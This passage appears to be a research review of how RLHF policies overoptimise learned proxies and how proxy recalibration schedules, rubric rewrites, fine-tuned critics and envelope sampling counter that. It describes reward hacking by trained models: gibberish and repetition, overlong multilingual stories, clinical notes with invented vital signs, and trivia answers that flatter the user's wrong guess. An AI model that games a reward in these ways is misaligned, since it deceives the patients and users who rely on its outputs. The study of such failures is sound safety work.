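Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely reason. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind this update, changes the logarithm of a response's probability. This logarithm can rise only until the probability reaches 1, but it can fall without limit, so lowering a bad response's probability from one in 100 to one in 10,000 improves the objective as much as lowering it from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If the responses come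 from the current policy, the downward pressure fades because a response that has become rare stops appearing in the training data. If they come from some other distribution, the same bad response can keep appearing, and training keeps lowering its probability, which eventually damages the whole model.

Le Roux and colleagues make this precise by subtracting a constant c, called a baseline, from every reward. Let μ be the distribution that the training responses come from and π the policy. Training then minimises, up to a constant,

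R⁺ KL(μ⁺, π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻, π) − c KL(μ, π)

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the rewarded and penalised parts of μ, and R⁺ and R⁻ are their total weights. The second term drives the policy away from bad responses without limit. A nudge corresponds to c = −ε, which turns the last term into a pull towards μ. When μ and π are identical, the nudge has no effect on average.

The continuous algorithm can still benefit from a nudge, even though it samples fresh responses for every batch. It chooses each word from only the five most likely options, and half of its training pairs consist of the best and worst of 16 responses. Both choices make μ differ from π. The algorithm also has a KL penalty, which Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, found necessary for learning from rejected responses. But the penalty's reference here is a running average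 of the policy's own weights, so it follows the policy and probably does little to stop a slow decline.

Two theoretical results also support the nudge. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained on another policy's outputs is guaranteed to improve when the baseline is below the average reward. Without the nudge, the two signals from each pair cancel out, so the baseline equals the average reward. The nudge lowers it by ε. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that lowering the baseline this way makes the policy cautious where data are sparse.

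A large nudge would lose useful information, because it partly ignores bad responses. Le Roux and colleagues' own method instead penalises a bad response less as it becomes rarer. With this method, accuracy on school mathematics was highest when good responses had only 10–20% of the total weight, so the bad ones are clearly useful.

The same kind of collapse occurs without a learned proxy. Le Roux and colleagues checked every mathematics answer exactly, yet a model trained with plain REINFORCE still ended up producing mostly unusable text. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the output of models trained to use search engines first turns into garbled letters and symbols, then into endless repetition. Negative signals outweighed positive ones for almost all of training.

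*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* gives a different explanation, in which the policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates, and labels on those outputs reinforce the error. In its experiments with small networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. The proxy score could help to distinguish the two explanations, because it should stay high if the policy is exploiting the reward model, whereas even a poor reward model should give garbled text a low score. The nudge cured the collapse without any change to the reward model, which favours Le Roux and colleagues' explanation.

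### Win rates and the thousandfold projection

The ensemble version of continuous labelling needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that one-off labelling reached with 200,000. Periodic and plain continuous labelling also helped, but less than the ensemble version, according to a review in The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. Asghari and colleagues also tried continuous training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This beat one-off labelling but did much worse than continuous training with a proxy, which can score many unlabelled responses.

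The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, where one-off labelling would need a billion. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two methods' curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the ensemble version and b₂ to one-off labelling. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂, and both must stay constant far outside the data. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for.

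The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If one-off labelling levelled off below that, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless. The measured tenfold gain is much more reliable, although the same simulator supplied the labels and scored the results.

### Label costs and retraining costs

Periodic labelling takes more compute as the period shrinks, because each refit goes through all the labels collected so far. With m equal rounds, training takes (m + 1)/2 times as much compute as a single fit, or 4.5 times for eight rounds, so halving the period nearly doubles the compute. A full refit after each of the 3,125 batches would take about 1,560 times as much as a single fit.

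Whether that matters depends on the price of a label. The table sets the cost of training on one comparison to 1 and uses invented label prices.

| Schedule | Total cost per label, if a label costs 1 | Total cost per label, if a label costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One fit | 2 | 101 |
| 8 rounds | 5.5 | 104.5 |
| 16 rounds | 9.5 | 108.5 |
| Refit after every batch | 1,564 | 1,663 |

If labels are cheap, eight rounds are worthwhile only if they reduce the number of labels needed by almost two-thirds. If a label costs 100 times as much as training on it, a reduction of just over 3% is enough. A designer who pays for expert grades or long simulations can therefore afford to restart quite often, though not after every batch.

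Continuous updating avoids the repeated fits, but it generates 32 responses for every label, compared with about four under one-off labelling.

### How much of the gain comes from frequency

Asghari and colleagues state that periodic labelling improves as the period gets shorter, but they report results for only one period, 400 batches, and none between that and updating after every batch. Their main comparison, at 20,000 labels, doesn't test periodic labelling because the first refit comes at 25,600 labels. Until then, periodic labelling takes all its labels from the starting policy, as one-off labelling does.

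The schedules also differ in ways that have nothing to do with frequency.

| | One-off | Periodic | Continuous | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels between proxy updates | All | 25,600 | 64 | 64 |
| Policy restarts | No | Every round | No | No |
| Pairs sent for labels | Random | Random | Random | Most disagreement |
| Policy also trains on best and worst of 16 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
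| Affirmative nudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The cleanest comparison is between the last two columns. The ensemble version also has a slightly more complex reward model, but the same change did not help the other algorithms, so its advantage probably comes from the choice of pairs. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) used ensemble disagreement to choose which prompts to label and included a stricter control that labelled the same share of prompts at random. Choosing by disagreement did better than random choice in all three paired runs.

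Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, come closer to isolating frequency. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs and varied only how often the copy that writes the responses received the latest weights. Accuracy on a mathematics test was 58.7% with a refresh at every step, 57.2% with one every 10 steps, 58.9% with one every 100 and 53.7% with none. The differences among the first three are small enough to be noise. On chat prompts, the win rate was 83.1% with a refresh at every step, 81.6% with one every 10 and 53.2% with none. Occasional refreshes thus gave most of the benefit. But the rewards came from an answer checker for mathematics and a frozen reward model for chat, so the experiment shows only how quickly training responses go out of date, not how quickly a proxy does.

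Instability can also be mistaken for an effect of the interval. *R3L* (2026) reports results on simulated household tasks with refreshes every 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. One standard algorithm scored 0.72, 0.72, 0.39 and 0.74. Someone who had tested only the first three intervals would have concluded that 10 steps was too long. With extra weight on positive signals, the scores were 0.81, 0.86, 0.78 and 0.76.

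An experiment on recalibration frequency should therefore use the nudge in every run. It could take the plain continuous algorithm and vary only the number of batches between proxy updates. For example, each run could start with the same proxy, fitted to 4,096 labels from the starting policy, and use another 20,480 labels over 320 batches.

| Batches between updates | New labels per update | Updates |
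|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 320 |
| 4 | 256 | 80 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 5 |

In all four runs, the policy would train on every batch, and each proxy update would use labels on the policy's latest outputs. An update after 16 batches would make 16 small adjustments to the proxy, so that all the proxies get the same amount of training. A fifth run would use its whole labelling budget on the starting policy's outputs and then freeze the proxy. Each run would need several random seeds and a final judge other than the simulator.

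In another set of runs, experts could label outputs as the policy produces them, but the proxy would not be trained on the labels until its next scheduled update. If these runs did as well as the first set, labelling the latest outputs would matter little, and a designer could send outputs to experts continuously while updating the proxy only periodically.

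## Scarce expert grades and a language model as the proxy

The simulator in Asghari and colleagues' experiments could judge 200,000 pairs of responses, while a human expert who reads every output closely might manage a few thousand. Ye and Benton designed their training loop for cases where expert grades are this scarce. Their proxy is a language model that reads an output, writes a critique and then gives a score, so an expert can correct it with written feedback as well as with numbers.

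### Two tasks and one measure

In the first task, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B writes stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stands in for the expert. It critiques each story and then grades it from 0 to 100. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for an AI alignment project and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which Claude Opus 4.5 grades. In each task, the proxy starts as the same model as the policy, prompted with the expert's grading instructions.

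For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs (eight in the story task). An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. The story runs had no KL penalty.

Ye and Benton measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (expert grade reached − starting grade) / (best grade − starting grade)

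Training directly on the expert's grades for roughly 100,000 outputs gave the best grade, raising the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Recovering 35% of the gap therefore means gaining about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans. Ye and Benton ended these runs by hand when the outputs became too uniform, and a different stopping point would have changed all the percentages.

Training against the original proxy without updating it recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. Recalibration must recover more than this to justify the labels it uses.

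### Rewriting the prompt when grades fall

The least label-hungry way to update such a proxy is to change its prompt. Ye and Benton did this on a triggered schedule, which worked as follows for stories:

1. The current policy writes stories and the expert grades them.
2. A strong language model reads ten of these stories, with the expert's and the proxy's critiques, and writes a rubric that tells the proxy how to score. It produces 20 candidate rubrics.
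3. The three rubrics that agree best with the expert on 800 other grades become the new proxy, which averages their scores.
4. The policy trains against this proxy for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average has not fallen by more than one standard deviation since the last check, training returns to step 4. Otherwise the loop starts again from step 1.

Only ten of the grades behind each rubric influence its text, and the other 800 are used to choose it from a set of candidates. Four rounds would need 3,240 grades if all were new, close to the total of about 3,000 that Ye and Benton report. The loop needs fewer new grades because it reuses those from its checks.

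For stories, four rounds recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 50 times fewer grades than direct training. For plans, three rounds also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer grades, but the original proxy had recovered 39%, so rewriting the prompts did not help.

Even for stories, the expert's grades rose little after the first rewrite, partly because the later rubrics gave nearly every story close to the maximum score, which left the policy little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a reward model's scores on the starting policy's outputs strongly predicts how fast the true reward rises. Some algorithms divide each advantage by the spread of scores within its group, but this mostly amplifies noise when the scores are nearly equal.

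The rewrites also became less accurate. After 350 training steps, new rubrics generally agreed with the expert less than the first ones had at the start. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that once a policy has optimised against a proxy, changing the prompt can no longer adjust the proxy's judgement much.

Giving the proxy the same five complete examples of the expert's grading for every story worked even less well than giving it rubrics. The proxy's grades often agreed well with the expert's at first, but the policy overoptimised against them sooner. Giving the proxy separate examples for each topic recovered about 35% of the gap, using around 5,000 grades. In the run with two examples per topic, the expert's grades then fell sharply at step 700, when the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

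Other studies had more success with prompted proxies. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) repeatedly refined rubrics for health and finance questions using strong and varied responses. Policies trained on these rubrics kept their gains much longer than those trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair of responses. Ye and Benton's rubrics, by contrast, came from ten random outputs of the current policy, which may well have shared the same faults.

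In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose changes to the training recipes of small language models. The true reward is the improvement in validation loss after a full training run, which takes about 45 GPU-hours for one of their larger models. Their proxy, GPT-6-sol, predicts this improvement from a list of past experiments in its prompt, which began with 100 results. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the team tested some of the policy's highest-rated proposals and added the results to the list, for a total of 100 additions. At step 96, the policy's proposals for one class of models improved the loss by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 14.8 when the 100 additions were random results included before training.

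New results may have helped here because each one could contradict a specific mistake. At first, the proxy overrated a change to the optimiser of one model family. With the original list, the share of that family's proposals making this change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64, but with the change's real results added, it fell to 8%. A rubric for good prose can't refute an error so directly. GPT-6-sol is also more capable than the policy it scored, whereas Ye and Benton's proxy and policy began as the same model.

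### Fine-tuning on a fixed schedule

Ye and Benton recovered much more of the gap by fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's full critiques and scores. They first train the proxy on a large batch of grades on the starting policy's outputs, then on a fresh batch after every fixed number of steps. After each proxy update, the policy continues training from where it left off.

| Task and schedule | Initial grades | Steps between updates | New grades per update | Gap recovered |
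|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, the heavy schedule used a third as many grades as direct training, and the ultra-light one used as few as a twentieth. For plans, full recovery took a tenth as many grades as direct training. The story figures work out to about 50,000 grades for the heavy schedule and 7,500 for the ultra-light one, each covering the initial batch and three updates.

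The light and ultra-light schedules recovered about the same share, even though the light schedule used three times as many grades. The ultra-light proxy was trained for nine passes over its grades instead of three, so both proxies had the same amount of training. Both runs became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton think better reinforcement learning settings might have prevented this.

The table gives little evidence about the effect of the interval. For stories, the longest interval coincided with full recovery but also with the most grades, and every run on plans used the same interval. Ye and Benton claim that the exact interval hardly matters within a reasonable range, but they report no sweep that varies only the interval. The results do show that intervals of 250 to 800 steps can work with this kind of proxy.

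The study also can't show whether a trigger is better than a fixed schedule, because the two used different proxies. But the trigger acts only after the policy has been damaged, and a short enough fixed interval can prevent that damage.

Very small updates can also make the proxy worse. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a small number of critiques initially made it agree with the expert less than the untrained model did, and only more data and several passes reversed this. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large initial batch. If later updates cause a similar drop, splitting the labels into many small rounds would make the proxy less accurate, although a proxy that has already learned how the expert grades may be less vulnerable.

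To test what the later grades contributed, Ye and Benton froze the proxy from each round and trained a new policy against it from the beginning. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting policy, but the later ones agreed better after several hundred steps. The proxies from the second and third rounds allowed full recovery without any updates, but the first, which used only grades of the starting policy's outputs, did not.

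The later proxies had also learned from more grades in total, but this probably doesn't fully explain their advantage, because they were no better near the starting policy. A team that plans to train several similar policies might therefore recalibrate while training the first one and reuse the final proxy for the rest.

### What a written critique adds

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's score directly, without a critique, on as much data as the heavy schedule used. The policy overoptimised against this proxy within 200 steps of every update, so an interval of 800 steps would be at least four times too long for it. Each update sharply raised the proxy's agreement with the expert on current outputs, but the agreement soon fell again.

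The expert's scores, however, turned out to be unnecessary. In another version, the proxy wrote its own assessment with the expert's critique in its prompt. Ye and Benton removed assessments that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the proxy on the rest, so that it learned to reach similar judgements without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the prompt had included the expert's score, the same as ordinary fine-tuning with that amount of data.

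The score-only proxy differs in two ways. It never learned from critiques, and it doesn't reason before giving a score. Another study suggests that reasoning alone is not enough to make a better proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing to match the choices of a larger judge. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the larger judge.

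With judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at a rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The reasoning judges had learned only from whether their final choice was right, without any expert critiques to imitate. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But the result fits the idea that Ye and Benton's proxies improved because of the content of the critiques.

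*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that a judge choosing between two outputs is often right by luck, so rewarding correct choices can also reinforce bad reasoning. Rewarding the judge for critiques that resemble human ones worked better on several benchmarks. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into reusable grading criteria and reports gains on seven benchmarks and in policy training. Both methods train a second model to extend the critiques to data that has only outcomes, which would help when an expert has time to write only a few critiques.

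### When the true reward should rise

A proxy doesn't have to reproduce the expert's scores. It has to push the policy in a direction that the expert would also reward. Ye and Benton derive a condition for this by treating one training step as a small change in the probability π(y) of each output y:

change in π(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A_proxy(y)

Here η is the step size and A_proxy is the advantage according to the proxy. The expected true reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all outputs, where R is the true reward, so it changes by

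η × E[A_proxy × R]

where E is the average over the current policy's outputs. The proxy advantages for a prompt average to zero, so subtracting the mean from R makes no difference. The change is therefore

η × ρ × σ_proxy × σ_true

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the true ones, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards. To a first approximation, the true reward rises if ρ is positive and falls if it is negative.

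The table gives an invented example with four equally likely stories and η = 0.01.

| Story | Proxy score | Proxy advantage | True grade | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | +15 | 70 | 28.75% |
| B | 70 | +5 | 60 | 26.25% |
| C | 60 | −5 | 65 | 23.75% |
| D | 50 | −15 | 45 | 21.25% |

The step raises the average true grade from 60 to about 60.9, even though the proxy ranks B and C in the wrong order. If A, the story the proxy ranks highest, had a true grade of 30 instead, the same step would lower the average from 50 to about 49.4.

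*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that a similar result is exact when a policy imitates only the outputs that a proxy counts as successes. The true gain at each decision then equals the covariance of the proxy and true advantages, divided by the average proxy reward. SEAL's outer loop is roughly this type of update, since it trains on the winning self-edits.

### How the correlation decays

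Ye and Benton found that the correlation between proxy and expert advantages falls during training, and usually falls faster for proxies that are easier to overoptimise. Lin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of advantages, which is closely equivalent. With the original list of 100 experiments, it fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128, so by the end the proxy was moving the policy in the wrong direction. With updates to the list, including a fourth after step 96, the similarity stayed between 0.50 and 0.71.

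They also had the proxy use each list to score the same set of proposals, which the policy wrote at step 96. It ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated list but only 46% with the original, slightly worse than guessing. The proposals and the model were the same, so the difference must come from the additional results.

A positive correlation does not guarantee that the true reward will rise. In the later rounds of Ye and Benton's rubric experiment, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's grades fell. Their first-order estimates nearly always predicted a rise, even when the true reward was falling. Around step 560 of one run, the estimate did predict a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that failures such as incoherent or overlong text can make the expert's grades collapse suddenly.

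This weakness follows from the formula, which weights every output by its current probability. Suppose one story in 1,000 is gibberish and the proxy scores gibberish highly. The problem will barely show in a sample of current outputs, but training will make gibberish more common. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that proxy errors on sufficiently rare outputs have little effect on training. But the probability below which their guarantee holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so a longer interval gives rare errors more opportunity to affect training.

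The same paper shows that some proxy errors help training. If a proxy gives a low score to a mediocre output that the policy writes often, it can keep the policy from settling on that output and speed up progress towards better ones. A measure that counts every disagreement as harmful can't reflect this. Shang and colleagues' alternative measures usually predicted training results better than plain ranking accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted them only weakly. In Raychev and colleagues' study too, some judges saved partway through their training produced better policies than the more accurate final versions.

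Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee based on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, but it requires penalizing the policy for moving away from the one on which that correlation was measured. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

Measuring the correlation also takes about 1,000 expert grades, ten times as many as one of Ye and Benton's checks on the average grade. Measuring it every 50 steps in a 2,000-step run would take 40,000 grades, more than five times as many as the ultra-light schedule allows. The correlation is more useful for choosing between candidate proxies of the same kind, since the same grades can be used for all of them. Among Ye and Benton's rubrics, those with higher initial correlation usually led to better policies.

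### From a model expert to human experts

Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds, and runs on identical data could differ noticeably. The difference between 35% and 39% on plans is therefore uninformative, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference between prompted proxies at 35% and fine-tuned ones at 80% or more.

It is less clear how well the results carry over to human experts. When Opus 4.1 grades the same story repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points. Human judgements of research can be much less consistent. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. After the researchers discussed their ratings in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the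 judgements they were most confident about. Each update would need more grades if the grades were noisier, so a tenfold saving with a model as the expert might be smaller with people.

Models may also judge research differently from human researchers. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from 92 of the clearest comparisons and estimate that researchers would agree with its answers 77% of the time. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the expert and proxy from the plan task, performed close to chance, and the best model reached 60%. Ye and Benton's result still shows that a proxy can learn another model's standards from a few thousand grades. But for research plans, recovering the whole gap means doing well by Opus 4.5's standards, and human researchers might rank those plans differently.

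Grading time also affects the schedule. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before any discussion. At that rate, the light schedule for plans would require 300 hours of grading before training began and 150 hours for each update. A check with 100 grades would take 10 hours, so checking every 50 steps within a 250-step interval would add up to 50 hours per update. The proxy could also train on the grades from these checks.

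## Choosing which outputs get true labels

Ye and Benton's proxies could stay frozen through a whole new training run once they had learned from a partly trained policy's outputs. A designer might therefore get some of the benefit of later rounds in advance by predicting which outputs training will make common and labelling those first. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this called *envelope sampling*, which recalibrates a language-model judge once, before the main training run.

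Experts label n outputs drawn from a query distribution ρ, and the policy then trains against a judge corrected to fit those labels. Usually ρ is the base model, which is the policy before training. Its outputs are on-policy when training starts, but a small sample will probably miss any rare output that the judge overrates, and training can then make that output common.

### Recalibration error and coverage

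Let h be the true reward, j the original judge and r the recalibrated judge. In the idealised training that the researchers analyse, optimising a reward f produces a policy π_f by multiplying the base model's probability of each output by e^(βf) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Here β is the optimisation pressure, the inverse of the KL penalty's strength.

The *regret* is how far π_r falls short of π_h, the policy trained directly on the true reward, when both are scored by true reward minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

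regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

The last factor is the recalibration error, which is the variance of the judge's remaining mistakes over the labelled distribution. The variance excludes constant errors, which don't affect training.

C is the *coverage factor*, which plays the role of κ in Dann and colleagues' bound. If we gradually change the reward from r to h and train a policy at each point, C is the largest ratio of the probability that one of these policies gives an output to the probability that ρ gives it. The new idea is to choose ρ to make C as small as possible.

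### Building the envelope

Nobody can compute C directly, because it depends on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that h and r both belong to a class of rewards close to j. In a simplified version, the corrections that any two outputs need differ by at most S. The construction then has three steps:

1. Train a policy π_j against the uncorrected judge, and let s be the probability it gives to an output.
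2. Find the highest probability that any reward in the class could give that output. The extreme case raises its reward by S relative to all the others, which gives s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−βS)).
3. Do this for every output. The resulting values form the envelope. They add up to some number Z, which is more than 1, so divide each of them by Z to get a distribution.

This query distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor, Z. For any ρ, the ratio of the envelope to ρ, averaged under ρ, is Z, so the largest ratio can't be below Z. The result comes from Shtarkov's work on data compression in the 1980s.

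The table works through an invented case with three possible outputs, β = 3 and S = 1.

| Output | Probability under π_j | Highest possible probability | Share of the envelope | Chance of accepting a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 54% | 6% |
| B | 9% | 67% | 36% | 37% |
| C | 1% | 17% | 9% | 84% |

Labelling samples from π_j itself would give a worst-case coverage factor of 16.9, because output C could become about 17 times as common. The envelope reduces the factor to 1.8.

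A language model has far too many possible outputs to list, so the method uses *rejection sampling*. It draws an output from π_j, gets the output's probability s from the model, and accepts it with a probability that rises as s falls, as the last column shows. The accepted outputs follow the envelope exactly. In this example only one draw in 11 is accepted, but experts never see the rejected ones, so these waste computation and not the experts' time. The full method also limits the variance of the corrections, which tightens the limit S for some outputs.

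Rejection sampling can become impractical when βS is large. In some of the researchers' test settings, accepting one output would take billions of draws. They propose instead fine-tuning a model with a bonus for rare outputs, but have shown this to work only in small problems where they could list every output.

The optimality result is also limited to the coverage factor, but the recalibration error depends on ρ too. To remove that dependence, the researchers replace the error with an upper limit of S², which holds even without any labels. The envelope therefore shows where a mistake could do the most harm, which may not be where a label would improve the judge most. The researchers acknowledge that a designer typically can't verify the assumption that the judge is close to the truth.

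### Many rare bad outputs

A simplified example shows how much the choice of ρ can matter. It has one good output with a true reward of 0 and K bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives each bad output a positive score γ. The base model produces each bad output with probability ε/K.

When K = 100, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and β = 5, the judge is correct on 99% of the base model's outputs, but training against it raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%.

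Suppose each label corrects the judge only on the output that received it. Correcting the judge on all K bad outputs then requires drawing each of them at least once, which is the coupon collector's problem. If every draw were a bad output, chosen uniformly, this would take on the order of K log K labels, or about 520 here. Only a fraction ε of the base model's draws are bad, so sampling from the base model takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels, or about 52,000. After 520 labels on the base model's outputs, the judge would be right about only five or so of the bad outputs, and the trained policy would still write a bad one 59% of the time.

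With enough optimisation pressure, the envelope gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2(K + 1)), so it needs only about K log K labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no query distribution can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

In practice, corrections usually generalise. One example of an invented blood pressure may be enough to write a rule against all invented blood pressures, so there may be few separate errors to find. The factor of 1/ε remains, however, because finding even one example of an error takes about 1/ε draws from the base model.

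### Eight labelled notes

In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs, so it rewarded notes that made up plausible vital signs. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and figures for four other vital signs, and the judge gave it 18 out of 18.

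GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true reward, rating each note from 0 to 1 and counting invented values. Another model read eight labelled notes and rewrote the judge's rubric to fix the disagreements it found. The eight notes came from the base model in one condition and from the envelope in the other. The researchers then trained the note-writer on pairs of notes ranked by the new judge. The results are averages over three seeds.

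| Training updates | Three or more invented vital signs: base labels | Envelope labels | True reward: base labels | Envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The final difference in true reward is 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Almost all of it comes from avoiding a decline in true reward, since after 128 updates the policy trained with envelope labels was no better than the untrained model, within the margin of error.

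If 1.6% of the base model's notes contain three or more invented vital signs, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including one. Every rewritten rubric, including those based on the base model's notes, still had some rule against unsupported content, but the penalties differed. The rubrics based on envelope notes gave zero for any invented vital sign, while those based on the base model's notes only capped or reduced the score. One of the base-model rubrics generally capped the vital-signs score at 1 out of 2 for a false claim but gave 0 when a conversation contained no vital signs, so inventing them could still raise the score.

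An earlier run with older models and a single seed had a similar result. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 22.1% after training against the uncorrected judge, 17.4% with base-model labels and 0.2% with envelope labels.

### Trivia answers that flatter the user

The second experiment is close to the stylised example. A model answers a trivia question after the user has suggested a wrong answer, and it can choose only the right answer or the user's. The judge rewards agreement with the user. Because there are only two possible outputs, Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the effect of training exactly. The untrained model, which had helpful facts in its prompt, was wrong 3.1% of the time on 58 questions. Training against the uncorrected judge would raise this to 37.7%.

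After 256 labels, the error was above 33% when the labelled answers were drawn from the base model, but only 2.1% when they were drawn from the envelope. The base model nearly always gives the right answer, so most of its labels go to answers the judge already scores correctly, whereas half of the envelope's labels go to wrong answers. Labelling all 116 answers took an average of 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

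The experiment isolates the effect of the query distribution well, but it makes finding errors artificially easy. Anyone who knew both possible answers to every question could label them all, which would take 116 labels, whereas nobody has a list of the possible mistakes in clinical notes.

### Labelling the judge-optimised model directly

Envelope sampling starts from π_j, the policy trained against the uncorrected judge. A simpler method would skip the rejection step and label π_j's own outputs, much as iterated retraining does in its second round. Dandapanthula and colleagues compare the two methods in an appendix, and on clinical notes the simpler one did at least as well. The table gives results after 64 updates, with 192 notes per row.

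| Source of the eight labelled notes | True reward | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.589 | 29 |
| Envelope, accepting about 50% of draws | 0.630 | 11 |
| Envelope, accepting about 80% of draws | 0.666 | 4 |
| Judge-optimised model | 0.680 | 1 |

The results improve as the labelled notes become more like ordinary samples from π_j. The differences between the last three rows are mostly within the margin of error and don't suggest that the reweighting helped. The simpler method also chose 17 of the 24 notes labelled with the 80% setting.

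Reweighting is likely to do little for long texts, because any particular note has such a small probability that, at a moderate S, almost every draw gets the same weight and the envelope is practically identical to π_j. To make the envelope differ, the researchers tuned S for each conversation to reach a target acceptance rate, allowing values from 2 to 256. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, so the corrections for two notes can differ by at most 2, which makes S in this experiment more a sampler setting than an estimate of how wrong the judge might be.

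On trivia questions, the envelope had a modest advantage. After 256 labels, its error was 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for labels from π_j, and collecting all the labels took 450 draws instead of 1,055.

Labelling outputs from the envelope worked far better than labelling outputs from π_j in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts, scoring them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, π_j produces the first about 400 times as often as the second, so labelling its outputs corrected only the first error. Envelope labels removed nearly all of the regret. Repeated rounds could also correct these errors, because once the judge stops overrating the first output, the next policy will favour the second. A designer could choose between one round with wide coverage and several rounds that each find the largest remaining error.

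The envelope should also help when the judge underrates good outputs. Training against such a judge makes those outputs rare, so labels on π_j's outputs would seldom reveal the mistake. The envelope gives rare outputs more weight and can bring some of them back.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Envelope sampling ignores how sure the judge is. A more common approach is to get true labels for outputs where the proxy seems uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this during reinforcement learning in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the stronger judge. Their proxy was an 8-billion-parameter reward model, fitted to about 7,000 human comparisons, that takes two responses and predicts the difference in their rewards.

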